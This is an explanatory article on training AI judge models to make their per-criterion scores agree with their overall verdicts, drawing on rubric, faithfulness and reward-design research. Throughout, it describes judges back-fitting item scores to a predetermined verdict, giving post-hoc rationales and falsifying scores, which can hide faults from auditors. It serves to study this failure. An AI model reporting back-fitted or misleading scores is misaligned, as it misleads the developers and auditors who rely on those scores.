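# Training AI Judges to Make Item Scores Agree with Verdicts: Faithful Decomposition or Back-fitting

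## What item scores and verdicts are, and how they can come to agree

A judge model is a language model that evaluates another system's response and outputs scores or a preference. Developers use one where no program can check the answer, as with medical advice, an essay or a chatbot's conduct over a long conversation. Many judge models give a response both item scores, which rate it on listed criteria such as accuracy or clarity, and an overall verdict. The two can disagree, as when a judge gives a response low scores on most criteria but still rates it highly overall. A developer can train the judge to avoid this by rewarding it when the item scores and verdict match. It is unclear whether such a reward teaches the judge to assess each criterion and base the verdict on those assessments, or to settle on a verdict first and choose item scores that add up to it.

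### Criteria, weights and verdicts

The list of criteria is called a rubric, a term from educational marking. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. It sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric is a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Each criterion is also called an item, and the judge's score or answer for it is the item score. The definition also requires that the criteria be independent of one another and that an evaluator be able to check each one by itself. A rubric can meet these requirements whether or not a judge model treats its criteria independently.

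An aggregation rule turns the item scores into a total. The usual rule is a weighted sum, in which each item score s counts in proportion to a weight w:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

In an invented example, a chatbot answers a question about how long cooked rice keeps. The answer gives the wrong storage time and leaves out how to reheat the rice. It is easy to follow but rather curt. A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 10 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, which have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Scoring each criterion separately, it gives 3, 6, 8 and 4. The weighted total is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.0. Because the weights add up to 1, the total is also on a scale from 0 to 10.

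A yes-or-no checklist uses the same formula, except that each item score is 1 or 0 and the sum is usually divided by the sum of the weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A weighted sum lets strengths make up for faults, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones. In the rice illustration, an answer with 0 for accuracy and 10 for everything else would total 6.0 and score higher than the one above.

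The verdict is the judge's overall conclusion, either pointwise or pairwise. A pointwise verdict is a total score for a single response. A pairwise verdict is a preference between two responses. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a pairwise verdict does not show which aspects of either response are right or wrong. Comparing two pointwise totals also gives a preference. Item scores can agree with a pairwise verdict more easily than with a pointwise one, because their totals only need to put the two responses in the same order as the verdict, and many different sets of item scores do that.

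Developers also choose whether a formula or the judge combines the items into an overall score. Gunjal and colleagues compared explicit aggregation, where a judge checks each criterion independently and a formula combines the answers, with implicit aggregation, where the judge reads all the criteria and gives one score for the whole response. They used each as the reward for training a model on medical and scientific questions, and implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. Fixed weighted sums were easier to interpret but could be brittle, and the weights were hard to tune. This gives developers a decent reason to want an overall verdict as well as item scores, since the verdict may capture something that the fixed weights miss.

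Item scores can come from isolated scoring, with a separate model call for each criterion, or from joint scoring, with all the scores in one output. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses both. Its main method is isolated scoring, chosen to avoid halo, the tendency of one general impression to raise or lower all the item scores together.

### Why people want the item scores

One reason to collect item scores as well as a verdict is that they help diagnose faults in both the judge and the system being judged. In *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for this kind of evaluation, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations using six criteria. The judge matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On response length, it recognised 70% of the answers labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too wordy. A single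 overall score would have hidden that weakness. A developer who knows about it can rewrite or ignore the length criterion.

Auditors use item scores to decide which transcripts to read. Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, runs simulated conversations with a model, and a judge then scores each transcript on several safety-relevant dimensions to help researchers find the worrying ones. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a judge gave a bad transcript a reassuring score for deception, for example, because the transcript looked fine as a whole, researchers might never read it.

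Researchers also use item scores to train other models. Xie and colleagues combined item judgments into a weighted reward for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs sampled for the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. With a small judge supplying the reward, the trained model's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Errors in the item scores carry over into what the trained model learns.

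All of these uses depend on the accuracy score measuring accuracy. In the illustration, a developer who sees a 3 will look for a factual mistake, but one who sees a 7 probably won't, so the wrong storage time will stay in.

### The two links

Item scores deserve that trust only if each score depends on the evidence for its own criterion (the evidence link) and the verdict depends on the item scores (the verdict link). When both links hold, the judge's output is a faithful decomposition.

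A few lines of code can guarantee the verdict link without any training. Autorubric sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, then computes the verdict in software as the weighted sum of the scores, so the scores and verdict cannot disagree. In the rice illustration, one more point for accuracy raises the verdict by exactly 0.4, however the judge would have rated the answer as a whole.

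This does not change the evidence link, because the program adds up whatever numbers it receives, including ones that have little to do with the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, showed that the evidence link can fail badly even when the judge considers one criterion at a time. They took criteria that clinicians had written for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and had a language model write one response that met a given criterion and another that violated it. A judge that attends to the response should change its answer between the two, but the judge did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the response the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the judge reversed its answer in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another.

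The same researchers trained classifiers on the wording of the criteria alone, without the responses, and these predicted the judge's answers better than chance. This is weaker evidence than the reversal tests, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, whereas the reversal tests compare the judge with itself on the same item. However, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model well behind current ones, and the researchers acknowledge that ambiguous criteria or badly constructed responses may account for some of the failures. The percentages therefore don't carry over to stronger judges, though the same kind of failure remains possible in them. A weighted sum of the unresponsive answers would still have been arithmetically correct.

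A judge's explanations of its item scores do not establish how it reached them. Autorubric requires an explanation with every item judgment, but Rao and Callison-Burch call such explanations post-hoc rationalizations and say they do not replace human review. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also describes rationales that persuade human readers but cite features that did not affect the judge's decision.

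### Three routes to matching numbers

Suppose the developer in the rice illustration asks the same judge for an overall verdict. The answer reads smoothly, and the judge gives it an 8. The item scores total 5.0, which is 3 points lower.

A coherence constraint is a training signal or rule that requires the verdict to match the aggregated item scores. In its simplest form it penalises the absolute difference between the two. The judge can remove the penalty by lowering its verdict to 5. It can also keep the 8 and report different items:

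| Criterion (invented illustration) | Weight | Items scored alone | Items that fit a verdict of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 3 | 7 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 6 | 9 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 8 | 10 |
| Tone | 0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Verdict | | 5 | 8 |

Both outputs satisfy the constraint perfectly, and a reward that depends only on the gap is the same for either. Nor does the altered set look suspicious. Its scores differ from one another, and clarity is still the strongest point. Tone has replaced accuracy as the weakest, but an auditor who sees only the altered set cannot know that. (Each score has risen in proportion to its weight, which is the smallest adjustment that reaches 8 if one adds up the squared changes.)

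According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, a correlation between A and B seems to indicate that A causes B, that B causes A, or that the two have a common cause. These are useful candidate explanations for why a judge's item scores agree with its verdict, though the principle has exceptions. For example, bread prices in Britain and water levels in Venice have both risen for centuries, presumably without any causal connection.

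The item scores may produce the verdict. The judge notices the wrong storage time, gives 3 for accuracy, works through the other criteria and arrives at a verdict of 5. People reading a scored rubric assume the verdict was reached this way, and the process is faithful decomposition if the evidence link also holds.

The verdict may instead determine the item scores, which is called back-fitting. The judge has already settled on 8 and reports 7, 9, 10 and 5 because together they give 8. This can happen even when the item scores come before the verdict in the output, since the model's internal computation can already contain a tentative verdict on the whole response before it writes the first score.

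One general impression may also produce both the item scores and the verdict. Smooth prose, for example, can raise the scores for accuracy and completeness as well as the verdict. This effect is called halo. In this case the judge doesn't adjust any scores to match a target. If it gives 8 to every item and to the verdict, the weighted total is also exactly 8.0, because the weights sum to 1. Halo can persist even when software computes the total, because the impression still determines the item scores.

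One way to tell such routes apart, used in research on the written reasoning of language models, is to interfere with one part of the output and see whether the rest changes. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo this way. On long additions, putting random digits into the model's written working barely changed its accuracy, from 78.2% to 76.4%, but leaving the working alone and adding a remark to the instructions that favoured a wrong answer cut accuracy to 22.8%. The answers therefore did not come from the working. On school-level word problems, random digits cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8% and the misleading remark made no real difference, so the same model took a different route on these problems.

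That model is several generations old. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the method to models trained to reason at length. They concluded that a language model's real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining, where explaining means justifying an answer the model already favours. Their scheme has no arrow from the answer back to the reasoning, so back-fitting and halo would both count as explaining. The two can be distinguished in judges with numerical items and known weights, because only back-fitting adjusts the item scores to reach a particular total.

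Bao and colleagues also observed that reasoning with no causal connection to the answer is hard to spot from the text until the two contradict each other. If a judge reports item scores of 3, 6, 8 and 4 with a verdict of 8, the mismatch warns an auditor of a problem. Training with a coherence constraint removes that warning whether or not it fixes the cause.

People do something similar, both before and after they have made up their minds. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, had students rate a set of general claims, then read a libel case in which the same claims appeared as arguments for the two sides, give a verdict and rate the arguments again. The case was finely balanced, and of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 found for the company and 22 for the investor it was suing. Yet three quarters of them chose one of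 the top two levels of confidence, and their ratings of the individual arguments had shifted to support whichever verdict they gave. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, found such shifts in students told to put off the decision, and even in students who were only trying to memorise the case. They also note that, in the earlier work, changing a single argument shifted the ratings of others that had little or nothing to do with it. In people, then, item ratings and the verdict seem to influence each other while the decision is still forming. These experiments are not evidence about how a language model works, but they are a reason not to assume that a judge follows only one route.

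### Faithful is not the same as accurate

A faithful judge can still be wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's definition of an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it describes the model's own decision-making, and concludes that an objectively correct explanation may be unfaithful. Suppose the storage time in the rice answer was right, and the judge model scored the answer 3 for accuracy because of a false belief about rice. That score is mistaken but still faithful, because it came from checking the claim about storage, it would change if someone corrected the belief, and the verdict of 5 follows from it.

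Back-fitted scores can also be accurate by coincidence. A panel of food-safety experts might have given the answer the same 7, 9, 10 and 5. The scores would still be a poor guide to the next response, because the judge did not base them on anything about the rice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws a related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It suggests that when the stakes are legal, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

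Comparing a judge with human graders therefore measures only accuracy. In one Autorubric test, on university chemistry answers, the judge agreed with the human grading on 639 of 819 separate decisions, or 78.0%. The 180 disagreements may come from mistakes about chemistry or from the judge's general impression of the student's answer, and the judge may have reached some of the 639 matching decisions for the wrong reason.

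## Checking whether the listed criteria can account for the verdict

Before rewarding a judge for agreement between its item scores and its verdict, a developer should check that the criteria cover everything that ought to affect the verdict. If the list leaves out something important, the scores and verdict can disagree even when all of them are correct, and the judge would then earn more reward for an incorrect score than for a correct one.

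Suppose a second chatbot answer in the rice illustration gives the right storage time, explains reheating, and is clear and friendly, but then asks for the user's home address and date of birth. None of the four criteria covers privacy. An attentive judge gives the answer 9 each for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and 8 for tone. The weighted total is 8.9, but the judge's overall assessment is only 2.

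Under a coherence constraint, the judge has three options. It can raise its verdict to 8.9 and recommend an answer that tries to extract personal data. It can report everything honestly and take the penalty for a gap of 6.9. Or it can keep the verdict of 2 and lower the item scores, which requires making some of them very false. Cutting accuracy and completeness to 0 only lowers the total to 2.6, so the judge must also cut clarity to 6. A developer who reads those scores will look for a factual mistake that isn't there.

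If m is the effect on the right verdict of whatever the list leaves out, s the honest item scores and s′ the reported ones, then keeping both the right verdict and the constraint requires

w₁(s′₁ − s₁) + … + wₙ(s′ₙ − sₙ) = m

The weighted error in the item scores therefore equals the missing contribution (here −6.9). The judge can move this error between items but cannot reduce it. A pairwise verdict needs less distortion, because the second answer's total only has to fall below the first answer's 5.0, but that still means lowering it by more than 3.9 points. The judge is back-fitting the item scores even though it assessed everything correctly, which resembles the leakage that researchers find in concept bottleneck models with too few concepts.

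### What people do when the list falls short

University teachers who mark essays against fixed criteria have the same problem. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) reports discussions of it with academics from a range of disciplines. Experienced markers often found a piece of work brilliant overall even though it was not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even though it did well on all of them. They commonly adjusted the levels on the criteria until the formula gave the grade they thought right. Sadler suggests that the grade itself was harder to change because the marker had formed it from many cues during a long engagement with the work.

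Some markers never make separate assessments. Sadler cites a 1963 account of beginners who choose a total based on their general impression and then divide the points among the categories. Teachers were generally reluctant to discuss such adjustments with students or colleagues. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations, so it does not establish how often any of this happens.

Sometimes the marker knows which criterion is missing from the published list. Using that criterion openly breaks an implicit promise to grade students only on the list, and Sadler considers it unacceptable to spread the criterion's effect over the others. Writing a complete list in advance is also difficult. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection compiled from such lists had more than 50 and was still not exhaustive.

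A marker who deliberately changes scores at least knows the original ones. In Holyoak and Simon's libel-case experiments, students' ratings moved towards their verdicts although nobody had asked them to make the two agree. The students rated six disputed points from −5 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings so that positive numbers favoured the company. Before reading the case, students who would later find for the company averaged 0.37 and those who would find for the investor averaged −0.20, a difference just short of statistical significance. Afterwards, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56.

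The researchers' finding that a change to one argument can affect others came from an experiment with 64 students. The students read that the investor had a history of either honest criticism or unscrupulous manipulation. This history bears on the investor's motive, but it also changed the ratings on whether the investor's message was true and whether it had caused the company's collapse. Ratings on two broader questions about the internet moved the same way, but neither change was significant on its own. Information that belonged under one heading affected the scores under others, which is close to what happens when a criterion is missing.

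In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) applies such findings to trials and argues that misconceptions about how people reason lead to systematic legal errors. The shift in ratings can also reverse. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports experiments, using another legal case, in which people who switched their preferred decision also changed their evaluation of the facts to fit the new one.

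### How much of a preference the criteria capture

Criteria written by experts can miss much of what separates a better response from a worse one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers evaluate AI-written answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. The researchers had told the model to make each answer excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including analytical depth and precision, so they could compare the lawyers' judgments with an intended order. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers on an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. When the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the pairwise preferences and 0.150 for the rubric totals, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

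The difference is smaller for single judgments. The better answer won 66.9% of the direct comparisons and 54.2% of the comparisons between rubric totals, where guessing would give 50%. The rubric result is weak partly because answers from different quality levels received the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. If a judge correctly prefers one of two answers that tie on nearly every criterion, it has few honest ways to make the item scores favour that answer.

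This result is complicated by the fact that the better answers were usually longer. The researchers ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. Length may reflect real quality in legal work, or the lawyers may have used it as a shortcut. The researchers also could not determine whether these particular rubrics were poor or whether legal quality is hard to put into a list.

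Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, investigated how far better lists could go. They collected choices that people had made in the real world, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers upvoted, and turned them into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. For each task, they searched automatically for criteria that predicted the choices, and trained one model on the resulting scores and a fuller model that could also read the text. They measured each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a preferred text above one that people did not prefer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

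share = (AUC from criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

The criteria did not account for 34 to 39% of the predictable preference in creative writing and peer review, up to 28% in coding tasks, and up to 26% in mathematics. Adding more criteria helped only a little. For upvotes on short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 0.668. The model that read the stories reached about 0.79, or about 0.73 after the researchers corrected for features unrelated to quality.

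The researchers also tried better prompts, stronger judges and other ways of combining the scores, but none closed the gap. They still do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge, which people use but struggle to put into words. The result also depends on whose preference a developer wants to reproduce. Within peer review, the criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes and 58% of what was predictable about citations. Across the fields, the criteria captured expert selections more easily than crowd votes.

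One apparent remedy is to let a judge weigh the items instead of adding them up. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriterAlign* on 3,785 pairs of solutions to coding tasks. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had to predict whether people preferred the first solution, the second or neither.

| Criteria | How the judge assessed each item | How the items became a verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
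| None | – | One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Generated by a model | Each solution separately | Equally weighted sum | 47.5% |
| Generated by a model | Each solution separately | Sum with weights from a model | 49.6% |
| Generated by a model | Each solution separately | Final pairwise judge | 50.3% |
| Generated, subdivided and filtered | Each solution separately | Sum with weights from a model | 55.0% |
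| Generated, subdivided and filtered | Each solution separately | Final pairwise judge | 53.3% |
| Generated, subdivided and filtered | Both solutions compared | Final pairwise judge | 61.8% |

Always choosing the first solution would have been right 45.0% of the time, so the equally weighted sum was barely useful. A final judge did slightly better than the sums when using the simpler criteria, but slightly worse than the better of the two sums when using the refined ones. The final judge can't be credited with the whole rise from 47.5% to 61.8%, because the criteria and the method of assessing them also changed. The last two rows of the table suggest that comparing the solutions directly on each item made most of the difference. A model wrote these criteria and the judge is an older, mid-sized model, so the figures are weak evidence of how a strong judge would do with a rubric written by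 experts.

### Whether the list, the rule or the judge is at fault

A gap between the item scores and the verdict may also come from an error by the judge. In the original rice illustration, the accuracy criterion already covered the wrong storage time, so the right fix was to lower the verdict of 8.

Li and colleagues found errors in both the item judgments and the overall verdicts. Their judge favoured the first solution on 44.4% of item comparisons and the second on 31.5%, although people preferred each about equally often. The imbalance almost disappeared when they discarded item judgments that changed after the solutions swapped places. Giving the judge written guidance on how its earlier verdicts had differed from human preferences raised the accuracy of its overall verdict, made without item scores, from 60.4% to 64.4%. An incomplete list of criteria therefore cannot explain that part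 of the shortfall.

To find out which explanation applies, a developer can have people score a sample of responses on the criteria and have people give overall verdicts on the same responses. The developer then fits the aggregation rule to these human numbers:

human verdict = b₀ + b₁s₁ + … + bₙsₙ + e

The fitting chooses the weights b that best reproduce the verdicts, and the residual e is the part of a verdict that the items don't explain. Residuals are best measured on responses kept out of the fitting, since a rule with many weights can match the data it was fitted to by luck. If the residuals are no larger than the usual disagreement between two people's verdicts on the same response, the list and the rule are adequate, and a large gap in the judge's output is probably the judge's error. If they are much larger, the list or the rule needs revision. Regressing the judge's verdicts on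 its own item scores would not show whether the list and the rule are adequate, because back-fitted scores can match a verdict perfectly.

The people who score the items should not be the ones who give the verdicts. In Holyoak and Simon's study, students rated six points before reading a libel case and again after deciding it. Only one of the six earlier ratings correlated significantly with their verdicts, but all six later ratings did, at between 0.52 and 0.69. Some of the increase may come from seeing the arguments in context rather than from deciding the case, but anyone who had only the later ratings would have concluded that the six points accounted for the verdict very well. Asking people to recall their original ratings may not solve the problem. In a follow-up with 18 students, the recalled ratings were closer to their verdicts than to their original ratings, though the sample was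 too small to be sure.

Once the developer has the residuals, the largest ones are worth reading individually. Here are three from an invented sample, using the original weights:

| Response (invented illustration) | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Weighted total | Human verdict | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct answer | 8 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7.7 | 8 | +0.3 |
| Good answer that asks for personal data | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.9 | 2 | −6.9 |
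| Dangerous storage time, otherwise excellent | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.0 | 1 | −5.0 |

The answer that asks for personal data scores at least as well as the plain one on every criterion, yet people rated it 6 points lower. No set of positive weights can reproduce both verdicts, and neither can any other formula in which a higher item score never lowers the total. Unless the raters made a mistake, the list needs another criterion.

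The list already includes accuracy, which is where the dangerous answer fails, so the problem in that case is the weighted sum. Capping the total when accuracy is very low would fix it. Sadler describes a stricter version, the conjunctive rule, which requires a minimum level on every criterion, and suspects that markers often use such rules intuitively. Criteria can also interact in ways a weighted sum cannot represent. For example, a confident, friendly tone improves a correct answer but may make a dangerous one worse.

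A developer can also look for such cases before collecting any scores. Sadler proposes trying to find or write work that is outstanding but does not excel on all the criteria, and work that is strong on all of them but not good overall. If either attempt succeeds, the criteria do not fully represent quality.

Spangher and colleagues interpret their unexplained cases similarly. Two annotators looked at 50 texts per task that scored high under the full model but not under the criteria. The annotators often noticed clear writing, a twist or a novel idea, but frequently struggled to describe these qualities beyond naming them, which makes them hard to turn into usable criteria.

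The same researchers estimated how much a longer search for criteria could add. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

remaining gain ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the improvement from the latest round of new criteria, and μ is the fraction of that round's proposals that nobody had made before. If, for example, the last round raised accuracy by 1 percentage point and a fifth of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most about 0.25 points. The estimate assumes that the search finds the more valuable criteria first, so it could miss something rare but serious, such as a privacy violation in one response out of a thousand.

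These checks all use human verdicts as the standard, and Sadler points out that those verdicts can't be checked independently. If the residuals mostly correlate with length, as they might with the lawyers' preferences, adding a length criterion would improve the fit but might also teach the judge a human bias. The developer has to decide whether a feature should count, because a better fit doesn't show that it should.

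### Adding an "other considerations" item

Even a careful check will not anticipate every flaw. A developer can allow for this by adding an explicit item for whatever the list leaves out:

total = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ + o

Here o is an adjustment that can be positive or negative. In the illustration, the judge can report 9, 9, 9 and 8 for the second rice answer, set o to −6.9 and give the request for personal data as the reason for the adjustment. The verdict is 2, the constraint holds and none of the scores is false.

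Unfortunately, the same item can make any verdict agree with any set of scores, because the judge can set o to the difference between them. To give 8 to the answer with the wrong storage time, the judge could report its actual scores of 3, 6, 8 and 4, then add 3 points for general helpfulness. This is better for an auditor than a false accuracy score, because the adjustment is visible and in one place. But a reward for coherence would no longer push the judge to correct its verdict.

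Capping the adjustment restores some of that pressure, but also some of the original problem. With a limit of 2 points either way, the answer that asks for personal data cannot total less than 6.9 unless the judge also lowers other item scores. Penalizing the size of o creates a similar incentive to change item scores. A more useful approach is probably to allow large adjustments, require a specific reason and a quotation from the response for each, and have people read the largest ones. When the same reason keeps appearing, the developer can make it a criterion with its own weight.

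The "other considerations" item, o, also has to exclude anything the other criteria already cover. Sadler warns that the "overall assessment" criterion in some marking schemes leads to double counting. If the judge could use o for general quality, a wrong storage time would lower the total twice, once under accuracy and again under o.

Requiring a reason works well for a request for a home address, but less well for the qualities that Spangher and colleagues' annotators could recognise without being able to explain. If the developer accepts vague reasons, the judge can use them to justify any verdict. If the developer rejects them, a judge with a sound preference it cannot explain must again change its verdict, falsify an item score or accept the penalty.

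## Ways to build agreement between items and verdict into training

Once the criteria can account for the right verdicts, a developer has to decide how training should make a judge's item scores and verdict agree. The usual reward does nothing about this. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it, for a pairwise judge, as

R = 1 if the verdict matches the human preference, 0 otherwise

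Every part of the output earns the same credit, so the judge gets no direct feedback on how it chose and weighed its criteria. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, add a format reward that requires the judge to explain its assessment of each criterion before it decides. The judge could still find one response better on every criterion but choose the other, and it would earn the full reward if people had made the same choice.

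Developers can enforce agreement between item scores and verdicts more or less strictly. The strictest design computes the verdict from the item scores, and the loosest only removes training examples in which the two disagree.

### Computing the verdict from the items

When software computes the verdict as a weighted sum of the item scores, as in Autorubric, the scores and verdict cannot disagree. A developer can still reward the judge when the computed verdict is right, but the judge can earn that reward only by changing its item scores.

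*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to apply criteria that another language model writes for each user request. The judge marks each criterion true or false for a single response and explains why. Both models start from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Some criteria are hard rules, which come from explicit requirements in the request and have a weight of 3. The rest are principles, which cover general qualities such as clarity and have a weight of 1. The response's score is the weighted average of the judge's true-or-false answers.

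Such scores often tie. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace each answer with a margin, calculated from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the words "true" and "false":

d = P(true) − P(false)

score = (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

In an invented example with one hard rule and two principles, the judge answers true, true and false for each of two responses, so both score 0.8. If the scores instead use the judge's confidence margins, which are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2 for the first response and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.6 for the second, they become 0.52 and 0.02, which breaks the tie. On two benchmarks, yes-or-no answers produced ties in 140 of 488 comparisons and 115 of 444. Using margins broke 98 and 68 of these ties correctly and left most of the already correct decisions unchanged. Random numbers broke 63 and 67 correctly, so the judge's confidence barely helped break ties on the second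 benchmark.

The judge and the model that writes the criteria first get brief supervised training, in which the judge imitates item answers from GPT-5-mini. The reinforcement learning stage that follows uses only pairwise preferences. It starts with the judge, which scores both responses in a pair several times. A score for the preferred response earns 1 if it is above the rejected response's average, and a score for the rejected response earns 1 if it is below the preferred response's average. Otherwise the score earns 0. Training then switches to the model that writes the criteria, while the judge stays fixed. A set of criteria earns 1 if the judge ranks the preferred response higher when using it, and −1 if not. When the successful sets are long, the shortest one gets a small bonus. The two phases alternate three times.

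Reinforcement learning raised the judge's average accuracy at picking the better response from 69.3% to 73.1% across ten benchmark scores. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how often it judged individual criteria correctly. Their mathematical guarantee also concerns total scores. If the noise in the scores is symmetric, the expected reward exceeds one half exactly when the preferred response has the higher average score.

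Their own worked example suggests that the judge's answers on individual items can be wrong even when its verdict is right. A user asks how birding differs from bird watching. Response A says that birding is more active and often involves documenting birds. Response B says that people bird with their eyes and bird-watch with their ears. The judge correctly prefers A, but it fails B on a hard rule about directly addressing the question because B's distinction is inaccurate, even though B does address the question. The judge also fails A on a principle about focusing on the main distinctions, such as activity level and record-keeping, although A mentions both. With yes-or-no scoring, the judge's answers give A 0.6 and B 0. Correcting those two answers would give A 0.8 and B 0.6, but A would still win, so the reward would be the same.

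Computing the verdict did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Xu and colleagues trained a judge that states its own verdict, using the same base model as Jiang and colleagues and preferences from the same collection. It averaged 74.8% on the same ten scores. However, it read both responses side by side, whereas Jiang and colleagues' judge scored each one alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing the verdict.

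### Penalising the gap

A developer who wants the judge to state its own verdict can subtract a penalty from whatever other reward R₀ it earns:

R = R₀ − λ(V − (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ))²

Here V is the stated verdict and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the rice illustration, the gap of 3 between the judge's verdict and its item total adds a penalty of 9λ. A gap of 0.5 adds only 0.25λ, so squaring keeps the penalty small for rounding differences but large for big contradictions.

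Like a penalty on the absolute difference, this penalty cannot distinguish faithful item scores from back-fitted ones or from scores skewed by the halo effect. It also requires the verdict to be on the same scale as the total of the item scores. If the verdict is pairwise, a developer can only penalise the judge when its two totals favour the response it rejected.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, use a similar constraint for judges that check a conversation against a set of rules. A judge answers yes, unsure or no to whether the conversation breaks each rule, which count as 1, ½ and 0, and the verdict on the whole set should be

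V = max(s₁, …, sₙ)

The maximum replaces the weighted sum because breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set. When Liao and colleagues required six judge models to answer for every rule before giving a verdict, the verdicts almost always satisfied this equation without special training, so a penalty on the gap would have had almost nothing to correct. But when the set contained all 57 rules, in roughly 40 to 80% of conversations the same judges' verdicts contradicted the answers they gave when asked about each rule in a separate call. The researchers then trained a judge to match those separate answers, which is a different target from agreement within one output.

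### Adding a bonus for consistency

Instead of a penalty, the judge can earn a bonus whenever its output passes a consistency check:

R = correctness + λ × consistency

A reward named for consistency may not measure whether a judge's own outputs agree. The "Consistency Reward" in *FairJudge* (2026) gives a judge 2.0 when its pairwise verdict agrees with the ground-truth scores of the two responses and 0 when it doesn't, so for those comparisons it rewards correctness. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) does reward a judge for agreeing with itself. The judge compares the same two responses in both orders and earns +1 if it picks the same one each time and −1 if it doesn't, in addition to +1 or −1 for correctness. If the two terms had equal weight (λ = 1), and leaving aside small terms for length and format, a judge that picked the wrong response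 in both orders would earn 0 for each verdict, the same as it would earn for a correct verdict that changed with the order.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, tested a bonus of this general kind on models that answer questions about images. These models write out their reasoning and then give an answer, and the two sometimes conflict. To detect this, the researchers trained a small entailment classifier, which estimates the probability that the question and the reasoning support the sentence giving the final answer. GPT-5 labeled its roughly 90,000 examples. The classifier matched those labels 87% of the time overall, but only 81% on mathematics.

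Simply adding this probability to the reward cut the share of inconsistent outputs on one mathematics benchmark, MathVista, from 9.9% to 0.5%. But accuracy on all five benchmarks was 1 to 3 percentage points lower than with the researchers' modified method, and on three of the five it was lower than with no consistency reward.

Their explanation is how GRPO turns the rewards in a group of outputs into updates:

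advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Late in training, the answers in a group are often all correct, and the outputs then differ only in the bonus. If c is the consistency score, the advantage becomes

(λc − λ × mean of c) / (λ × standard deviation of c) = (c − mean of c) / standard deviation of c

λ cancels. In such a group, a bonus of 0.01 pushes the model as hard as a bonus of 1, and so does a small penalty on the gap between a verdict and its items. A developer therefore can't keep a coherence constraint gentle just by giving it a small weight. Cao and colleagues' modified method calculates one advantage for correctness and format and another for consistency, then adds them with separate weights. When all the answers are correct and properly formatted, the first advantage is zero and the weight on the second still limits its effect.

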